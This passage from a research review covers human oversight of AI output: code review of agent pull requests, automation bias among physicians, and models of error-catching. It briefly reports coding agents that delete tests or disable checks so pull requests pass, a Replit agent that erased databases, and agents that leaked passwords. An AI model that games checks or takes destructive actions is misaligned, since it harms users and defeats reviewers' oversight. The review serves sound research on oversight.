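The participants were the agent's users, so the 39% is not a direct measure of what a pull-request reviewer would catch. They had some advantages over such a reviewer, since each task involved a single function, its requirements were always available, and a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. But nothing depended on the result, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The 39% also depends heavily on the choice of defects, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another. Fregnan and colleagues' catch rate of 48% came from different people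 and different defects, so comparing it with the 39% cannot show whether AI-written code is harder to review.

Some professional developers also rely on passing tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. Some treated test results as a guarantee of correct code, partly because they found the agents' code hard to review.

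### When an AI reviews the code first

Many teams now have an AI tool comment on a pull request before a person does. In an earlier experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied how this changes the human review. They planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs, ranging from wrong logic to duplicated code and misleading documentation. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. They started with no prior review, a review by GPT-4, or a staged review that listed every planted fault and was presented as the work of an AI.

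| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Staged complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted faults. If developers had then found half of the remaining faults, as they did of all faults when working alone, the final reviews would have contained about 71%. They contained 50%. That leaves room for developers to have found only about one in seven of the faults that GPT-4 missed, or somewhat more if they threw out some of its correct findings. (This is a rough estimate, because it combines an average with a median.)

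Some of those faults may have been hard for people as well as for GPT-4, so the AI's review may not explain the whole shortfall. But developers who had the AI's review commented on fewer parts of the code and focused on the places it had marked, which is consistent with anchoring. They reported more problems overall, but two independent developers rated GPT-4's additional findings as less serious than the planted faults. One serious fault that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

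The experiment had 24 reviews per condition, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The differences in time, for example, were not statistically significant. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so the 42% figure is out of date. The staged review gives a better idea of what a strong tool would do. The final reviews were complete because developers accepted the findings on the list they received. That list included every planted fault, so this condition could not test whether people find what a strong tool misses.

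Studies of newer tools mostly don't measure how many defects the tools find. In Zhong and colleagues' data, which run to November 2025, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The low rate for AI suggests that many of its suggestions were not worth using, but it doesn't show how many defects the tools found. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for pull requests written by coding agents. Developers merged 127 (45%) of the 281 requests that had comments from AI tools but no recorded comment from a person, and 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. AI reviews may have helped less in getting requests ready to merge, or people may have spent their time on requests they already wanted to merge.

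Better AI reviewers will leave fewer defects for people to find, and may greatly improve a team's overall results. If a tool found 90% of defects and a person found one in seven of the rest, together they would find about 91%, with the person adding little more than one percentage point.

### More code for the same reviewers

Bodkin and colleagues found that a typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for submissions without detectable AI use and to 36% for those with it. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote slightly more comments per contributor but spread them over nearly three times as much code, as we would expect if they had about as much attention to give as in 2024. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*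 (2026) describe their work this way, and one says that the number of reviewers has not changed. Fewer comments per line need not mean more missed defects, since some of the additional code may be repetitive and need little discussion.

*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes similar pressure at Salesforce, where the volume of code grew by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. The time spent reviewing the largest requests levelled off or even fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them properly. The article promotes Salesforce's own review tool and gives no defect counts, but a company seems unlikely to invent a claim that its own reviewers had stopped keeping up.

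GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. GitHub sells Copilot and recommends letting it review first. These numbers measure how widely people use AI reviewers, not whether human review has become less thorough.

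Vendors can also present a lack of human review as an achievement. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a report by Qodo, which sells an AI review tool, that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. But 88% of the requests in Fregnan and colleagues' older sample had no human comments either, so Qodo's figure is weak evidence of what the tool changed. It also doesn't show that the requests without comments needed no review.

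AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company statements that Bodkin and colleagues collected. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His account doesn't show how common this is, but for work like this, whether anyone reads the code matters more than how many defects a careful reader would catch.

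*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found policies on AI contributions in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. Most of these policies allow such contributions, and 74% require human involvement. Requiring human involvement can shift some of the checking back to the submitter, who may know better than the reviewer what the agent was supposed to do.

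### What tests and rollback correct that reading does not

Reading alone would miss most defects at the rates above. If people review 72% of merged AI-assisted requests, as in Bodkin and colleagues' data, and notice half of the defects in them, they would catch 36% of all defects. For a bulk account with a 30% review rate, they would catch 15%. Real reviewers may do better by concentrating on risky changes, and software teams rarely rely on reading alone.

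A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, so it can expose faults in files the reviewer never opened, including old code that a new change has broken. It runs the same way on every later change. Most usefully, it turns a silent defect into a visible failure, the kind of problem that participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily recognised. A permanent test with a charge and an equal refund would have stopped the faulty billing code even if nobody had read it. A coding agent can also respond to a failed test before a person spends any time on the request.

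But tests only cover what their author thought of. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on security tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs, they confirmed that the code passed its functional checks but was insecure. In one example, an agent had to stop outsiders from slipping commands into a program. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous instruction in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input, though a program that scans code for known weaknesses flagged the problem. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so the study shows that this type of failure occurs, but not how often today's agents produce it.

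The agent may also write the tests itself. If it misinterprets a requirement, its code and tests can contain the same error, and the tests will still pass. GitHub warns that some agents get a pull request to pass by deleting tests or switching off checks, and advises reviewers to look for such changes first. It also recommends asking for a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. This gives the reviewer evidence that the test can detect the intended fault, which passing tests alone do not provide.

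Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a program after a change has gone live. It can correct a defect that reviewers and tests missed, and the team doesn't need to understand the fault first. But it can only limit how long the defect does harm. It works best for obvious faults, such as a crash or a sudden rise in failed payments. If the billing code ignored refunds, the program would otherwise run normally, and the team would have no reason to roll it back until a customer or an accountant noticed the wrong balances.

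Restoring the old code would not correct the balances already calculated, and some harm cannot be repaired. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that erased databases, and agents that have leaked passwords and other sensitive data. Reverting the code does not make a leaked password secret again. Bodkin and colleagues point out that in AI research, a flaw in the code can carry over into a model trained with it, and removing the flaw may require retraining the model. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to ask for a rollback plan when a change is risky. For changes that delete data or send it elsewhere, the plan also needs a backup or a way to limit what the code can reach.

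## Why does seeing the AI's answer first make its errors harder to catch?

The radiologists in Nottingham missed cancers that they had found in the same images without AI, so they had the skill to find them. Seeing the AI's output seems to have hindered them. A laboratory analyser, as Sánchez points out, gives a doctor data to interpret, whereas a diagnostic AI supplies an interpretation. A doctor who reads that interpretation first judges the patient with one answer already in mind.

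The resulting mistakes take two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls commission and omission errors. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite contrary information, and an omission error by failing to act because the AI gave no prompt, such as overlooking a cancer the AI didn't mark. These categories don't explain why the mistakes happen.

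### Three explanations

Suppose a program labels a heart recording as normal although it contains a faint murmur, and a physician then listens to it. If the cause is anchoring, the physician starts from the label and doesn't adjust enough after hearing the murmur. This could happen even if the physician knew the label was a guess. If the cause is trust, the physician hears something odd but accepts the label because the program is usually right. Doing so is reasonable if the program is right more often than the physician, but it lets some errors through. If the cause is reduced search, the physician plays the recording once instead of three times and never hears the murmur.

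The causes can work together, since people who trust a program have less reason to search. But they should produce different results when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Cause | Reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer | Reviewer knows that the AI is often wrong | Reviewer examines the decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Mostly protected | Still pulled towards the answer | Still pulled towards the answer |
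| Trust in a usually correct source | May still give way | Stops giving way | May still give way if any doubt remains |
| Reduced search | Protected, having already searched | Searches properly | Catches the error |

### Physicians who judged first still gave way

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. Their 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers themselves. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen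 display also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where chance was 50%. Harder sounds don't explain the drop, since the unaided answers of those who judged first did not get significantly worse.

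Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants. In the last block, those who judged first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and wide variation within groups, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it counts against relying on it as a safeguard.

Participants who judged first were also less accurate in their final answers than in their unaided ones. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer there gave up a correct one. Trust in the AI explains these switches better than anchoring or reduced search. Neither of those fits well, because the people who switched had already listened and committed to the right answer before they saw the AI's.

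A Swedish experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 images of eardrums, then diagnosed them again with suggestions from an invented AI. In 322 cases, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis after a participant had given the right one, and the participant abandoned the right answer in 174 of them (54%). Participants would probably have changed some of these answers on a second viewing anyway, but how many is unknown because no group viewed the images twice without AI.

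Giving way can be rational. If a physician and an AI make independent errors on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

P(AI right | disagreement) = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the physician's. For a physician who is right 80% of the time, an AI with 96% accuracy is the better bet in 86% of disagreements. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, it is right in only 27% of them. Participants who believed the stated 96% therefore had good reason to give way at first. Their mistake was to continue after the program had failed.

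Participants had some evidence that the AI had become less reliable. A physician with 80% accuracy would disagree with it on about a quarter of the sounds in the first block and four fifths in the last. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability on their own, and only 18 reported it when asked about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged first also lost confidence in their unaided answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the program. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* similarly finds that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

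Real programs rarely fail so completely or so quickly, and a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice. Every participant also went through the four blocks in the same order.

### Errors that nobody looked for

The clearest evidence that reviewers search less comes from an experiment in which the reviewers were language models. Lijo told some of them that the program drafting a brief made errors 3% of the time, when the real figure was 30%. These reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Reviewers that had the true rate looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Misplaced trust did harm here only by reducing the search. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through came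 from reviews where they had not looked up such a line.

The results for people are less clear-cut. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants produced evidence of a defect but misread it, and the Nottingham radiologists' eye movements changed only slightly. More searching would therefore help people, but it would not catch every error.

The evidence for misplaced trust and reduced search is stronger than the evidence for anchoring, though anchoring may well contribute. None of these experiments isolated anchoring, which would require showing reviewers an answer they knew was worthless and testing whether it still influenced them.

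### How overall accuracy hides the loss

AI assistance can make people worse at catching errors without changing their overall accuracy. A team led from Sampura Research, with members at the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and elsewhere, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*). The raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

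In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without this help and 61.7% with it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, however, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Where Sonnet was right, it rose by 7.3 percentage points. Sonnet answered 65.3% of all questions correctly, so the results for 1,000 questions look roughly like this:

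| | People right without AI | People right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers in one row and lost 56 in the other. A small gain on a large group of questions almost cancelled a large loss on a small group:

change in accuracy = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

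The loss is harder to see in overall accuracy when the AI is more accurate. If an AI were right 95% of the time and caused the same two shifts, people's overall accuracy would rise by about six points, even though they would correct 44% fewer of its errors. The gain in the first row matters little for downstream review, because the AI had already answered all 653 of those questions correctly and reviewers could at best leave its answers unchanged.

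In a second form of help, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone again fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method was meant to leave uncertain answers to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly checked its work instead of supplying their own.

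In safety work, average accuracy can hide an increase in the more serious kind of error. Without AI, raters correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot. With Sonnet's candidate answers, they rejected 81.2%, so the share of dangerous plans they let through rose from about 10% to 19%, even though they became more accurate on the safe plans.

Raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers in random order, without its ranking or confidence, so simple deference to its favourite cannot fully explain these results. But when the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test of deception and 16% in a test of which reply a user would prefer. The reasons printed beside the answers may have persuaded them.

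In one example of how this could happen, raters chose between two replies to a user who had asked about the harmful effects of music on hormones. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. All three unassisted raters chose that reply, as the original user had. Sonnet's comments called the question about the film out of place, and Gemini filled in that it was an irrelevant or invented reference. All six assisted raters chose the other reply. None of the raters could see the earlier conversation to check whether the film had come up.

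The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues recruited people separately for each condition and cannot show that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also sorted the questions by the answers each model gave alone, and those answers could differ from the advice that raters saw. For two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it advised people. The drop is large and appeared with both forms of help, but its exact size is uncertain.

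### Wrong advice for trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

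Physicians whose AI suggestions included errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose suggestions had no errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, and the second group did so in 90.5%.

The average gap of 14 points across all six cases again understates the effect. If the errors did harm only in the three faulty cases, the gap in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

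However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both the harm of bad suggestions and the lost benefit of good ones, and some physicians might have made the same mistakes without the AI. The trial does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not close the gap. The cause remains unclear, because anchoring, trust in the AI and a less thorough search would all lower scores.

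### When reviewers spoil correct answers

People can also trust an AI too little. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the program was right 90% of the time and the participants using it 81%, so they would have done better to accept every answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with others who had only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored well above both, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

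Schlicker and colleagues relate their results to a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They cite it to support the claims that people can make results worse than a reliable AI achieves alone, and that an unreliable AI can make results worse than people achieve unaided.

Hedman and colleagues' participants in Sweden showed both failures. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83% when the invented AI was right and fell from 41% to 25% when it was wrong. The AI helped them overall, raising their accuracy from 64% to 75%, but they were still less accurate than the AI itself, which was right on 18 of the 21 images (86%). As reviewers of its diagnoses, they would have corrected a quarter of its errors and replaced 17% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

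Such reviewers do net harm if the AI is accurate enough. For Choudhury and colleagues' clinicians, the limit was roughly 75%. In general, if reviewers correct a share c of the AI's errors and spoil a share s of its correct outputs, review does net good only while the AI's accuracy is below

c ÷ (c + s)

| People | AI's errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs spoiled (s) | AI accuracy above which review does net harm |
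|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues' doctors and students | 25% | 17% | 60% |
| Shi and colleagues' raters, without AI | 37% | 24% | 61% |
| The same study, with Sonnet's candidates | 21% | 16% | 56% |

These limits are equally rough. In Shi and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's answers reduced both false and useful corrections, and the limit fell slightly.

A label alone can change how much reviewers correct. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes a *PNAS Nexus* experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts reviewed identical grading recommendations. Some believed the recommendations came from an AI, others from a human grader. When a recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if it supposedly came from an AI. Parker reports that the resulting gap was 22% larger under the AI label, but gives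 neither the grades nor any measure of which ones were right. Distrust of the AI could therefore have led to false corrections or to better grades, depending on whether the harsh grades were deserved.

Of the three explanations, anchoring cannot account for this result alone. It would have pulled both groups equally, because they saw the same recommendations, so beliefs about the source must also matter. The effect may depend on the task. The French radiologists were also more willing to overturn an AI's judgment than a colleague's, but the AI label had no clear effect on the 385 developers who judged code revisions.

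### When people trust too much and when too little

When an AI's accuracy changes, people's trust in it seems to change less. As the heart-sound experiment shows, moderate trust is too low for a program that is right 90% of the time and much too high for one that is always wrong. Reviewers are therefore more likely to rely too little on an AI that is better than they are, and too much on one that has become worse than they believe or that fails on cases they could have judged correctly themselves.

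*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that physicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already think. If so, a reviewer's own first answer may protect them from a wrong suggestion, but it can also keep them from accepting a correct one.

People are also more likely to defer when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The same review describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI. On hard cases, people may follow advice they doubt because they have no better answer. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study reported less trust in advice on cases they found difficult.

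Experience helps, but it doesn't always make people better at resisting bad advice. On the three eardrum images where the AI was wrong, medical students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17% when they saw its answer, and that of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors still did better, but mainly because they had started higher.

In Leroy, Lee and colleagues' *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians in training were never right when the AI was wrong, while fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. Only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, too few to measure the difference well. The clinicians were highly confident whether the AI was right or wrong, so their confidence did not show whether they had avoided its mistakes.

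## What happens to checking when volume rises and errors become rare?

A better AI usually produces more items to review and makes mistakes less often. The reviewer then has less time for each item and may go through a hundred that contain no errors. Higher volume and rarer errors can each lower the share of errors the reviewer catches, but only the lower error rate leaves fewer errors to catch.

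### Less time for each item

Lijo treats checking as a search. If an item contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It assumes that the reviewer looks steadily, with no better idea of where the error is. If κ is five minutes, each further minute finds about 18% of the errors that remain.

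Suppose that κ is five minutes, the AI gets 5% of items wrong and a team has 30 reviewer-hours a day.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Errors | Share found | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 15 | 70% | 4.5 |
| 600 | 3 | 30 | 45% | 16.5 |

Doubling the volume more than triples the escaped errors, because there are twice as many errors and reviewers miss a larger share of them. Twice as many reviewers would bring the catch rate back to 70%, but nine errors a day would still escape. Getting back to 4.5 would take about 95 reviewer-hours, or an AI that was wrong only 1.4% of the time. Giving half of the items six minutes each and skipping the rest would not help, since 19.5 errors would escape. Reviewers find the most in the first minutes they spend on an item, so it is better to spread the time evenly unless they know which items are more likely to be wrong.

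This kind of time pressure affects code reviewers whose colleagues submit nearly three times as much code as before, and moderators who have 18 seconds for each post.

### How long it pays to look

Lijo's model implies that if reviewers can choose how long to check, know the AI's error rate and minimise total cost, a better AI will let them work faster, but the same share of items will still go out with an error. This holds until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

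The derivation is short. Let q be the share of items with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error that the checker finds, and c the minutes needed to deal with one that escapes. After V minutes of checking, the chance that an item still contains an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds roughly a fraction 1/κ of such errors, and each find saves c − R minutes. The checker should stop when another minute of checking saves exactly one minute:

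q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) ÷ κ = 1

which rearranges to

q × e^(−V/κ) = κ ÷ (c − R)

The left side is the share of items that go out with an error. The right side doesn't contain q, so this share is the same for a poor AI and a fairly good one. If q is below κ ÷ (c − R), even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 0.85%.

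| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Items that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The catch rate falls from 92% to zero even though no reviewer has become careless, so a low catch rate does not always mean the reviewing was bad.

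The result assumes sound repairs, at most one important error per item, no false alarms, and a checker who decides in advance how long to spend. It also assumes that the checker counts the full loss from an escaped error, which often falls on somebody else. In the example, a checker who counted only 60 of the 600 minutes would check only if the AI was wrong more than 10% of the time.

Misjudging the AI's accuracy also causes losses, and overestimating it causes larger ones than underestimating it. If the AI is wrong in more than about 8.5% of cases, a checker who thinks it is ten times as accurate as it really is saves about 12 minutes per item but lets through ten times as many errors. After accounting for those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per item. Underestimating the AI's accuracy by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes.

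An overloaded team can't follow the rule. Reviewers in the first example have three minutes per item, which is already less than they should spend, so a more accurate AI does reduce escaped errors in proportion to the drop in its error rate. Three minutes would be as long as the rule calls for only if the AI's error rate fell to about 1.5%.

### Where the model breaks down

Lijo tried other detection curves and found that the share of escaped errors was no longer constant. The share also changes if the checker stops at the first error found. In that case, 0.60% of items go out with an error when the AI is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is more accurate. If a search can be completed, such as comparing only nine figures with a source, a full check can catch every error.

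The detection law fails more seriously for errors that a reviewer would not recognise however long they looked. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) distinguish random misses, which a second look may catch, from misses that recur whenever the same person sees the same item. They had 20 students look for a letter T among Ls in 300 displays, each shown twice. The share of targets missed both times was very nearly the product of the two miss rates, as expected if the misses were random.

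That supports the law for clear letters on a plain grey background. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for a certain patient won't find that out by rereading the prescription. If a fifth of the errors in the volume example were ones the reviewer lacked the knowledge to recognize, the reviewer would miss 6.6 errors in 300 items instead of 4.5, and extra time could not reduce the number below three.

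Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, in the same experiment that showed that a falsely low error rate discouraged checking. The reviewer, a version of Claude, could look up each of nine figures in a business brief. It found 32% of planted errors when allowed one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine, which fits a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. In the prompt, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

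When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of reviews at 2%, every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and every line in all reviews at 10% and above. Checking rose abruptly with the error rate, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. The test couldn't confirm that escaped errors stay constant, because full checks caught every error. It also provides no direct evidence about people.

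People also search for longer when they expect to find more. In *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, Fanshawe (2015) analysed two studies by Reed and colleagues in which experienced radiologists looked for abnormalities on 30 chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays were abnormal, but the researchers led the radiologists to expect different proportions. Those who expected 30% to be abnormal spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal X-ray, while those who expected 73% spent 17 to 18 seconds. Fanshawe estimates that the first group searched about half of each image and the second nearly all of it, assuming that radiologists search at a constant rate and stop at the same level of remaining doubt.

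### When there is little to find

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the displays, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that researchers have since found this effect, known as the low-prevalence effect, with baggage scans, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

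One early objection was that people see the rare target but press the "absent" key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, birds and other objects. Misses rose from 10% when half of the displays had a tool to 31% when 2% did. Among participants who could take back their last answer, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained missed disease in radiology, where readers take 30 to 90 seconds per scan, and cited a 2003 study in which prevalence made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy.

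Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital practice. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed only 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

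Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study when they were in the laboratory. But one might expect them to take more care with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers, but this is the most relevant evidence for a reviewer who checks a very accurate AI.

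A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may simply have been harder to recognise. Still, reviewers who regularly correct an AI's wrong dates may be poorly prepared to catch a much rarer error, such as an invented allergy.

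### A change of standard more than a loss of skill

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other items about as well as when targets were common, but they required more evidence before reporting one. According to current theory, they also stop searching sooner. Other explanations put more weight on attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered.

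Laboratory studies may overstate the effect. It was larger when participants learned after every display whether they had been right, because they were constantly reminded that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn the answer after each item, so they may be less affected. But the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues didn't routinely get immediate answers in the clinic either, and they still missed far more there.

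A stricter standard for making corrections also reduces false corrections, which matter more as the AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 10,000 items wrong. An eager reviewer catches 88% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct items, which leaves 12 + 198 = 210 errors. A cautious reviewer catches 70% and wrongly changes 1%, which leaves 30 + 99 = 129. The cautious reviewer leaves less total harm unless a missed error is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false correction. A missed cancer may well be that much worse than a needless recall, but the difference is probably smaller when both mistakes are equally trivial, as in a product description.

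### Does attention fade over a session?

When errors are rare, reviewers also go long stretches without finding one. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and many laboratory studies have since found a similar decline in vigilance. Some employers require regular breaks for this reason. Yet *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. The wartime radar study reported a decline, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not. Airport screeners allowed to work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Norwegian radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers over the first hundred cases they read, but the researchers couldn't count missed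 cancers.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed scans from 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 specialists. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the readers' cancer detection did not measurably change. The share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The same fall occurred when two readers went through a batch in opposite orders, so easier cases coming last did not cause it.

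These readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55. Under the detection law with a fixed κ, a reader who found 80% of cancers in 74 seconds would find only 70% in 55. No such loss appeared, perhaps because the readers became more efficient as they settled in, or because they saved time on obviously normal scans rather than doubtful ones. They set their own pace and chose their own breaks. Their results give good reason not to assume that attention fades after half an hour, but they don't show that a manager could halve the time for every case without harm.

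### When most warnings are false

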